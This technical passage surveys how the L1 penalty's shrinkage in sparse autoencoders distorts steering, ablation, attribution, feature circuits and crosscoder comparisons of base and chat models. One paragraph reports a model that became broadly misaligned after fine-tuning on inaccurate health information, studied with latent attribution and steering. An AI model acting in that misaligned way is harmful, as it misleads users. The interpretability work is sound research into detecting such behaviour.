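Frequent latents also matter despite being few. If 79 latents each fire on more than 10% of tokens, they contribute an average of at least 7.9 active latents per token. The SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* with the largest number of frequent latents had an L0 below 100, so less than 0.06% of the dictionary could account for a tenth or more of the active latents a researcher sees on an average token.

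Penalising frequency directly is another way to reduce these latents without shrinking activations. Smith and colleagues observed that an L0 penalty depends only on the average firing frequency, so a few latents can fire constantly if others fire less. They added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency $p_i$:

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on half of all tokens is penalised six times as much as under the plain L0 penalty, while one that fires on 1% is penalised only 10% more. This penalty nearly eliminated the very frequent latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the plain penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Frequency-weighted interpretability tended to improve. *Gemma Scope 2* later also used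 a penalty on frequent latents.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this made the SAEs better, because the penalty may just split one unreadable latent into several that fire less often. Sun and colleagues object to such penalties more generally, because if the model uses some directions on most tokens, an accurate SAE should have latents that fire on most tokens.

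## Effects on steering, ablation and circuit attribution

Researchers use SAEs to intervene on language models and to trace how the models produce their outputs. Steering strengthens or reverses a latent's contribution, ablation removes it, and attribution estimates how much it affected the output. Shrinkage affects these methods only where they use the activation computed by the SAE.

Let $g$ be the strength at which a latent's direction $\mathbf{d}$ best fits the input, and $g - s$ the activation that the SAE reports. For an isolated latent under an L1 penalty, $s$ is λ/2. The full activation vector is the reconstruction plus an error term:

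$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

When the L1 penalty shrinks a feature's activation from $g$ to $g-s$, the reconstruction contains $(g-s)\,\mathbf{d}$ and the error term contains the remaining $s\,\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction. Most methods add the error term back after changing the reconstruction, so the researcher controls only the latent's part of the feature, and the remaining $s\,\mathbf{d}$ reaches the language model unchanged.

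We can calculate how much $s$ distorts steering, ablation and circuit attribution. Researchers have measured how models respond to all three methods, but hardly any experiment has varied only the amount of shrinkage.

### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

The simplest way to steer is to add a chosen multiple $c$ of the decoder direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}$$

The reported activation does not appear in this formula, so shrinkage has no effect on the result. (If the L1 penalty tilted the direction during training, the tilt still matters.)

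Clamping sets the latent's activation to a fixed value, whatever it was before. Researchers usually choose a multiple $k$ of the largest activation they have observed for that latent. If the feature's greatest strength is $g$, the largest observed activation is $g-s$, and the clamped value is $k(g-s)$ instead of $kg$. Where the feature is present, the error term adds $s$ back, so the total is

$$k(g-s) + s = kg - (k-1)s$$

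Clamping therefore falls short by $(k-1)s$. With $g = 4$, $s = 0.5$ and $k = 5$, the total is 18 instead of 20. Where the feature is absent, the error term adds nothing, so the total is 17.5.

| Multiple k | Intended strength | Actual, feature present | Actual, feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −20 | −17 | −17.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 35.5 | 35 |

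The shortfall is proportionally larger for weaker features. If a feature's greatest strength is 1 but shrinkage reduces its latent's largest activation to 0.5, clamping the latent to five times that activation gives 2.5 instead of 5 where the feature is absent. Two latents clamped to the same multiple can therefore be steered at quite different fractions of the intended strength.

A researcher who raises $k$ until the model's behaviour changes will compensate for the shrinkage without noticing. The bias matters more when comparing an L1 SAE with an unbiased one at the same $k$, because the L1 SAE steers less strongly. Matching the lengths of the two SAEs' steering vectors would avoid this problem.

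### How sensitive models are to steering strength

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping latents of their L1-trained SAEs at every token while keeping the error term. When they clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its largest activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for code errors to three times its largest activation made the model invent an error message for correct code. Clamping the same latent to −5 times its largest activation made the model ignore a real error.

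Most of the experiments used multiples between −10 and 10. At around ±100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The useful strength varied between latents and usually lay outside the range of activations in the training data.

Shrinkage raises the multiple that researchers need, but by far too little to explain these values. Suppose a feature changes the model's behaviour once it reaches its greatest natural strength. With $g = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, the required multiple where the feature is absent would rise from 1 to 1.14. For the multiple to reach 5, the penalty would have to remove 80% of the feature's greatest strength. The L1 SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B had γ values of at least 0.916, which suggests that strong activations lose far less than that.

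Templeton and colleagues instead suspect that changing only one feature may require a much larger adjustment because a feature normally occurs together with related features.

They also steered without an SAE. For seven concepts, they averaged the model's activations over a few prompts that contained the concept, subtracted the average for prompts that did not, and added a multiple of the difference. Again, too large a multiple produced nonsense and too small a multiple did nothing. These steering vectors don't use latent activations, so shrinkage cannot explain why the strength mattered. For two concepts, the vectors worked about as well as the SAE's latents, but for the other five, only the latents steered the model usefully.

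Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated this kind of steering on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs. They reproduced the basic effect but found it fragile, because the results depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context. A roughly constant shortfall could explain a small part of the sensitivity to strength, but not why a setting that works in one context would fail in another.

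### What ablation leaves behind

To ablate a latent, researchers set its activation to zero and keep the error term, which subtracts the reported activation from the input:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (g-s)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Ablation leaves an amount $s$ of each feature in place. With $s = 0.5$, that is an eighth of a feature of strength 4 and half of a feature of strength 1.

If the model's output depends linearly on the feature, the measured effect is too small by the same fraction. A nonlinear response can make the error larger. Suppose a later neuron fires whenever the feature's strength is above 0.4. Ablating the latent lowers the strength from 1 to 0.5, so the neuron still fires and the feature appears to have no influence on it.

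Researchers often replace an activation with its value on another input instead of with zero. Shrinkage then cancels out if the latent fires on both inputs, because both activations are too low by about the same amount.

| Strength on first input | Strength on second input | True change | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The cancellation fails for latents that fire on only one of the two inputs, which are often the latents researchers care about most. For example, a latent that detects plural nouns would fire on "The teachers" but not on "The teacher".

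An ablation experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much the remainder matters in practice. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. The classifiers relied heavily on gender. They then found the latents that most affected the classifiers' output, judged which were irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. The table gives accuracy on balanced data, where a classifier that ignores gender should predict gender with about 50% accuracy.

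| Model and SAEs | Stage | Profession | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, L1 | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Pythia-70M, L1 | After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Pythia-70M, L1 | After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | Original | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | After ablation | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU | After ablation and retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% |

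The retraining used the same biased biographies, so it rewarded the classifier for using any remaining information about gender. Accuracy on gender still was close to 50% with the L1 SAEs, so any gender information that shrinkage left behind was too weak to matter much in this task. The two rows of SAEs are not a controlled comparison, because the models, dictionary sizes and ablated latents all differed.

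The size of an ablation does not reliably predict its effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked latents by a statistical measure of how their activations varied with the model's output. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%, although this changed the activation vector only a quarter as much. The model's sensitivity to a direction can matter much more than a moderate error in the latent's strength.

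One could measure how much shrinkage distorts ablations by refitting an L1 SAE's activations and repeating the ablations with the refitted values. In the Pythia-160M study discussed earlier, which comes close to this test, optimising the activations generally made interventions on latents work better. But optimisation also corrects errors unrelated to shrinkage, so the improvement doesn't show how much shrinkage had impaired the interventions.

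### Attribution and weak latents

An SAE can have millions of latents, and ablating each one separately would take a separate run of the language model. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. Let $m$ be a number that summarises the output, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The contribution of latent $i$ is approximately

$$f_i \,\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

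The term in brackets is the gradient along the latent's direction, or how fast $m$ changes as the strength of that direction increases. Shrinkage does not change this gradient, because the error term keeps the activation vector exact. It affects only the latent's activation, so a latent whose true contribution is $g$ times the gradient gets a score of $(g-s)$ times the gradient.

Suppose two latents have perpendicular directions, strengths of 4 and 1, and a gradient of 1 each. With $s = 0.5$, the contributions are:

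| | True contribution | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Strong latent | 4 | 3.5 |
| Weak latent | 1 | 0.5 |
| Error term | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

The total is correct, but a fifth of it is now assigned to the error term. The strong latent also appears seven times as important as the weak one, rather than four. If a researcher discards everything with a score below 0.75, the explanation will omit the weak latent.

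The error term's score is not a reliable sign of this shrinkage, because the errors from different latents can cancel. If the weak latent's gradient is −1, its true contribution is −1 but its attribution is −0.5. The error term then contains 0.5 of each latent's direction. Their contributions cancel, so the error term's score is zero even though both latents' scores are too small in magnitude.

These figures assume that the latents don't overlap. In the earlier example with three overlapping latents, the L1 penalty made one latent fire even though its feature was absent, so attribution would overstate that latent's contribution.

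### Why the usual check misses shrinkage

Researchers usually test attributions by comparing them with the effects of ablation. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attributions but only 0.12 with activations.

Guo and colleagues ran a broader test on four combinations of a language model and an SAE, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Where ablating a single latent had an effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear regression of the output on the latent's activation. The gradient's predictions also closely matched the effects of steering the model by a small amount.

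These results are good evidence that gradients predict the effects of interventions, but they don't measure shrinkage. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the reported activation, and ablation subtracts that same activation, so the two results still agree if both are too small by half. The sign test is even less sensitive to shrinkage, because active latents keep positive activations and the signs of their attributions never change.

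One version of attribution does not use the reported activation at all. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI ignore the SAE's encoder and project the activation vector onto each decoder direction. If $L$ is the language model's loss on a given completion and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation vector, their score for a latent is

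$$-\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

This estimates how much the loss would rise if the projection returned to its average value. The projection was introduced to keep the method simple, but it also avoids shrinkage. For an isolated latent, $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is exactly $g$.

The projection instead includes interference from other latents. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and true strengths of 2 and 1, the projections are 2.6 and 2.2. The L1 activations, 1.6875 and 0.6875, are closer to the true strengths. A latent that the encoder switches off can also get a large score if its direction is similar to that of an active latent.

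Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested their scores by steering. They took a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and scored each latent by how differently it contributed to aligned and misaligned answers. The 100 highest-scoring latents included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. They did not test scores based on the encoder's activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether avoiding shrinkage helped.

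### Error nodes in feature circuits

A feature circuit is a graph of the latents that produce a particular behaviour and the connections between them. Marks and colleagues build one from SAEs trained at many places in a language model:

1. Run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers".
2. Record the activation of every latent and the error term of every SAE, at each token.
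3. Use gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each of these took its value from the other input.
4. Keep those whose average estimated effect exceeds a threshold, then select the connections between them in a similar way.

An error term that passes the threshold becomes an error node in the graph. This node is a vector that can point in any direction, whereas a latent has one activation and one direction. Including error nodes makes the graph add up to the original model, but the part they represent remains unexplained.

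On tasks where the model must match a verb to its subject, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 explained most of Gemma 2 2B's. Explaining half of the performance with individual neurons took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. However, the small circuits included error nodes, and performance dropped severely when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes for the residual stream. Removing only those for the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

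Shrinkage contributes to these nodes, but several other things do too:

- features too weak to activate their latents
- features for which the SAE has no latent
- differences between the learned directions and the true ones

All of these can occur without an L1 penalty. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, and their circuits also contain error nodes.

Most of the error probably comes from causes other than shrinkage, because correcting shrinkage with Wright and Sharkey's multipliers left nearly all of the squared error on Pythia-70M. Comparing two inputs should reduce shrinkage's share further, since the missing amounts cancel for latents that fire on both.

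Little else is known about what error nodes contain. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the nodes directly, so they labelled each one by its position in the graph and the latents around it. Their residual-stream SAEs for Pythia-70M left 4% to 15% of the variance unexplained, but even a small share can have a large effect on the output.

Another of their results suggests that the part of a shrunken feature left in the error term is often too weak to produce the feature's effect. Removing a few nodes from a circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even when every error term stayed in place. If the error terms had held a large part of the relevant features, the model should have kept some of its performance.

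### Integrated gradients and jumps

A single gradient is accurate only if the output changes in a nearly straight line as the activation changes. Marks and colleagues found that it usually works well but underestimates effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two values. For a function $F$ of several activations $v_i$ and a starting point $\mathbf{b}$, the attribution to activation $i$ is

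$$(v_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial v_i}\big(\mathbf{b} + t(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{b})\big)\,dt$$

If $F$ is differentiable, these attributions add up exactly to the change in $F$. In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a short sum. Marks and colleagues used ten points, while *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark that measures how latents in one SAE affect latents in the next, uses five points and starts from zero.

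The encoders of Gated and JumpReLU SAEs are not differentiable at their thresholds. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 0.5 and its encoder value rises from 0 to 1. The derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so integrated gradients give 0.5, but the activation rises by 1. The derivatives leave out the jump of 0.5 at the threshold, so averaging over more points does not recover it.

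A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 has the same derivatives on both sides of the threshold as a ReLU whose encoder bias lowers every value by 0.5. Above the threshold, however, the ReLU's activation is 0.5 lower. Integrated gradients therefore treat the JumpReLU latent as if it applied soft thresholding, subtracting the threshold from its activation much as an L1 penalty subtracts λ/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list this difficulty among the limitations of Gated SAEs and specifically mention the method of Marks and colleagues.

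The problem arises only when the calculation passes through a threshold. Researchers estimate a latent's effect on the model's output by changing its activation after the encoder has applied the threshold. The rest of the language model responds smoothly to this change, and Marks and colleagues route the gradient around the SAEs in later layers. Guo and colleagues also note that a JumpReLU threshold affects the size of an edit but not the gradient of the output.

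A gradient-based estimate of how one latent affects another in a later layer has to differentiate through the later SAE's encoder, where a small change in the input can switch a latent on or off.

### The cost of jumps between layers

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured this effect for TopK SAEs, whose latents also jump when they enter or leave the top $k$. Li scaled down one latent at a time in one layer and recorded how the activations in the next layer's SAE changed. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations.

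One of the five pairs has a counterpart with ReLU encoders, trained on the same layers of the same model. These ReLU SAEs have the same width and training budget as the L1 SAEs of Marks and colleagues and are probably the same ones. The table compares how well two methods predicted the changes in the next layer. The ordinary method uses gradients and assumes that the same latents stay active. Li's method uses gradients to predict every latent's encoder value, then reapplies the activation function. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

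| Activation scaled to | TopK, ordinary | ReLU, ordinary | TopK, Li's method | ReLU, Li's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.794 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.022 |
| 50% | 0.781 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
| 90% | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

When a latent went to zero, the ordinary method was about ten times less accurate for the TopK SAEs than for the ReLU SAEs. Latents also crossed zero in 69% of cases in the ReLU SAEs, but these latents accounted for only 5% of the squared change. A ReLU latent's activation decreases gradually, so it is already close to zero when the latent switches off.

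Soft thresholding causes both the bias and this smoothness. The next table shows how a downstream latent with a cutoff of 0.5 responds when its feature's strength changes by 0.2. The prediction is the change in strength times the latent's gradient before the change.

| Feature's strength | Change in L1 activation | Prediction, L1 | Change in JumpReLU activation | Prediction, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
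| 2 to 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |

Far from the cutoff, both designs' activations change by the correct amount because a constant $s$ cancels. Near the cutoff, the L1 activation changes too little and the JumpReLU activation changes three times as much as it should. The gradient does not capture the JumpReLU latent's jump, but in the middle row the gradient's prediction equals the change in the feature itself.

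This helps to explain Li's most surprising result, that better predictions of the SAE's activations gave worse predictions of the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted activations into Pythia-70M and tested how well they reproduced the effect of an intervention on subject-verb agreement. Li's method had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary method and 0.237 for predicting no change.

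Li traced the problem to the error term. In the middle row of the table, the feature still has a strength of 0.4 after its JumpReLU latent switches off, and that 0.4 moves into the error term. Li's test kept the error term from before the intervention, so it lost what remained of each such feature. Across the public TopK pairs, the latents that switched on or off typically represented a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the actual change in the activation vector, compared with 0.045 times for the ReLU pair.

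Li's measurements come closest to directly comparing L1 and unbiased SAEs on any of these tasks, but they do not isolate the effect of the activation function because the SAEs also differed in sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. The TopK SAEs kept 16 latents per input, while the residual-stream SAEs of Marks and colleagues averaged between 54 and 108, depending on the layer. The ReLU SAEs left 17% and 22% of the variance unexplained in the two layers, compared with 13% and 16% for TopK.

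The figures may not apply to JumpReLU or Gated SAEs either. In a TopK SAE, a latent that enters the top $k$ usually pushes another out, so each crossing tends to cause two jumps. A JumpReLU latent crosses its own threshold without displacing any other.

There seems to be no similar comparison of L1 and unbiased SAEs for steering. It would need to match both the decoder directions and the steering strength, since two separately trained SAEs may steer differently for reasons unrelated to shrinkage. Refitting the activations of a single L1 SAE would keep the directions the same.

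## False differences between two models in crosscoders

Shrinkage can also mislead researchers who compare two models. Companies usually fine-tune a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so it probably leaves most of the model's features unchanged. Researchers use model diffing to look for the features that changed, which could include harmful ones that nobody thought to test for.

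Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an autoencoder with one set of latents for several models or layers. To compare a base model with its chat version, researchers run both on the same text. Each latent computes a single activation from the two activation vectors:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

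Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model. The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors and an L1 penalty that includes the lengths of both directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|_2\big)$$

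If only the chat model represents a concept, the latent's base direction doesn't improve the reconstruction, and the penalty pushes its length to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used the lengths of each latent's base and chat directions to sort the latents. They trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and the latents fell into three clear groups. Most were shared, and between four and five thousand were specific to each model, but most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

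Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, asked whether a base direction of length zero really means that the base model lacks the concept. They scored each latent by its relative norm. If $u$ is the length of the latent's chat direction and $v$ the length of its base direction, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac12 + \frac{u-v}{2\max(u,v)}$$

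The score is 0.5 if the two lengths are equal and 1 if the base direction has length zero. They called a latent chat-only if it scored at least 0.9 and shared if it scored between 0.4 and 0.6. They identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept that both models represent look chat-only.

### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, its latent has an activation of 1, and λ = 1. In terms of the two lengths, $u$ and $v$, the loss is

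$$(2-u)^2 + u + (0.4-v)^2 + v$$

The one-latent problem applies separately to each model, so soft thresholding subtracts 0.5 from each strength, stopping at zero. The chat direction gets a length of 1.5 and the base direction a length of 0. The base model still represents the concept at strength 0.4, but all of that is now in the error term. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The relative norm in this example is 1. Without the penalty it would be 0.9, which is barely high enough to count as chat-only. The error is larger if the concept has strength 1 in the chat model. The relative norm should then be 0.8, but the penalty leaves lengths of 0.5 and 0, so it is again 1. The penalty exaggerates differences even when it shrinks neither strength to zero. For example, strengths of 2 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, which raises the relative norm from 0.75 to 0.83.

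These zeros depend on how the penalty combines the two lengths. If the penalty joined both directions into one vector and used its length, $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, the lengths in the first example would be about 1.51 and 0.30, which are both too small but in the correct ratio. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this joint penalty does not produce model-specific latents. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of the two lengths, and recommended the joint penalty only where finding such latents is unimportant. Researchers therefore treated zeros as evidence about the models even though they had chosen a penalty that encourages zeros.

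Minder and colleagues' training loss uses half the length of each error instead of the squared length. For an isolated latent with a constant activation, the cut would therefore be twice the penalty coefficient times the length of the model's remaining error, rather than λ/2. With their final coefficient of 0.041, any contribution to the base model smaller than about 8% of the error's length would be reduced to zero.

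### Latent decoupling

The second fault can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent apologies with the same direction, at strength 1. This direction is active in both models for apologies in emails, only in the chat model for apologies in refusals, and only in the base model for apologies in song lyrics. An accurate crosscoder would have a shared latent for the emails, a chat-only latent for the refusals and a base-only latent for the lyrics.

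A crosscoder could instead use just two latents. A chat-only latent would fire on emails and refusals, and a base-only latent on emails and lyrics. Leaving shrinkage aside, both versions reconstruct everything perfectly and incur the same L1 penalty:

| Input | Active latents, accurate version | Penalty | Active latents, two-latent version | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Shared | 2λ | Chat-only and base-only | 2λ |
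| Refusals | Chat-only | λ | Chat-only | λ |
| Lyrics | Base-only | λ | Base-only | λ |

The two-latent version also uses one fewer latent, which favors it when the crosscoder's dictionary is limited. But its chat-only latent has a relative norm of 1, even though the base model represents the same concept on every email. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

The two versions differ under an L0 limit, because the accurate one needs one active latent on emails and the other needs two. With the accurate version, a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed average number of latents active per input, could use the spare active latent to represent something else.

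Mishra-Sharma and colleagues were puzzled to consistently find nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, often with similar meanings. They reproduced this symmetry in synthetic data by drawing features from a common pool and letting some of them appear in the two models at different times. Decoupling may also help explain the symmetry, because it creates exclusive latents for both models.

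In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so not all of them are mistakes. Separate latents are correct when two models use the same direction on entirely different inputs.

### Latent scaling

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues adapted the per-latent scale factors that Wright and Sharkey used to correct shrinkage. Their method, latent scaling, measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in each model:

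1. Take the latent's chat direction $\mathbf{d}$ and its activations $f(x)$ on many inputs.
2. For each model, choose a target vector $\mathbf{y}(x)$ for every input, and find the multiplier β for which $\beta f(x)\,\mathbf{d}$ fits the targets best.
3. Divide the base model's multiplier by the chat model's.

Least squares gives the multiplier directly:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_x f(x)\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{y}(x)}{\|\mathbf{d}\|_2^2\,\sum_x f(x)^2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

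A ratio ν near 0 means the concept is missing from the base model's targets, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models' targets. If $\mathbf{d}$ is a unit vector and the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, β is the concept's strength times the fraction of the latent's firings in which the concept is present.

The two ratios detect different faults because they have different targets. The error ratio's target is the model's activation vector minus the contributions of all the other latents. Complete shrinkage raises this ratio because no other latent has accounted for the concept in the base model. The reconstruction ratio's target is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. Decoupling raises this ratio because other latents contribute the concept to the base reconstruction.

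In the first shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 1.5. The error multipliers are 2/1.5 = 1.33 for the chat model and 0.4/1.5 = 0.27 for the base model, so the error ratio is 0.2. The table also covers the other cases, again ignoring shrinkage in the decoupled case.

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, strengths 2 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
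| Complete shrinkage, strengths 1 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Decoupling, concept in both models on 80% of firings | 0 | 0.8 |

Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

The reconstruction ratio can also wrongly reject a latent, because its target includes every other latent. Suppose a concept exists only in the chat model, but its direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that of a shared latent that always fires with it at the same strength. The multipliers are then 0.5 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model, giving a ratio of 0.33 instead of 0. The latent would still pass, but it might not if the overlap were greater.

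### L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B

The main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder, each with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token, on web text and chat conversations. The relative norms gave very different pictures of what chat tuning had done:

| Group | L1 | BatchTopK |
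|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the two checks, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. A looser standard counts a latent as false only if its ratio is above 0.6. By that standard, 2,132 of the 3,176 L1 latents (67%) were false, compared with one of the 134 BatchTopK latents.

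The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more real differences. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder and counted how many had both ratios below a threshold. BatchTopK had more at every threshold. Their published totals are 301 against 13 at a threshold of 0.2, and 979 against 201 at 0.4. (The BatchTopK totals seem to cover more than the matched set, since the figure for a threshold of 0.8 is 3,269.)

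The false latents were also harder to interpret. When a language model explained the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, the ones with the highest ratios got the lowest scores. This may be why Lindsey and colleagues had trouble interpreting so many of theirs. The BatchTopK latents' scores did not decline in this way, and many of these latents had clear meanings. One fired on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the claim that it is in Paris. Another responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?"

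Besides using different sparsity methods, Minder and colleagues gave the two crosscoders different starting weights. The BatchTopK crosscoder also explained more of the variance, about 88% compared with about 84% for L1. This better reconstruction could explain some of the drop from 3,176 chat-only latents with L1 to 134 with BatchTopK, but hardly all of it.

### Closing the gap between the models

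A latent can pass both checks without affecting the chat model's behaviour, so Minder and colleagues also tested how the latents affect predictions. They ran the base model up to layer 13, replaced the base contributions of some latents with their chat contributions, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

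Replacing all the latents closed about 59% of the gap for both crosscoders over 512 full responses, and about 78% over nine tokens near the start of each response. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, but divided it poorly among latents.

Minder and colleagues tested whether relative norms identify the important latents by splitting each set of 3,176 latents into halves by relative norm. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher norms closed 50% of the early gap and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK. Researchers with an L1 crosscoder can therefore find its useful latents without retraining it.

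Neither crosscoder captured all of the difference between the two models. Over full responses, replacing only the error terms closed slightly more of the gap than replacing the reconstructions. Much of the remaining difference was concentrated at a few positions. About 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's real activations at only those markers closed at least as much of the gap as using the more chat-specific half of the latents.

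### Other models and kinds of fine-tuning

The main test covers one layer of one small model, but Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table uses the looser standard, with a cutoff of 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparently new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 1 |
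| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |

The L1 result holds across three model families and several kinds of training. An L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on Gemma 2 2B also shows signs of both faults, so one team's training code is unlikely to be the cause.

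The last two rows are weaker evidence for BatchTopK. It produced no false differences for the reasoning and medical models because relative norm identified nothing as new in either model. All the tests used middle layers of models with at most 8 billion parameters. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an old one that now fires on different inputs.

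### Finding small differences without the L1 penalty

Even without the L1 penalty, a crosscoder is biased towards shared latents, because they help to reconstruct both models while an exclusive latent helps with only one. Suppose a shared latent would lower the error by 0.6 in each model, and an exclusive latent would lower it by 1 in the chat model. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because it lowers the total error by 1.2. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the top latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, so the number that passed the checks did not rise.

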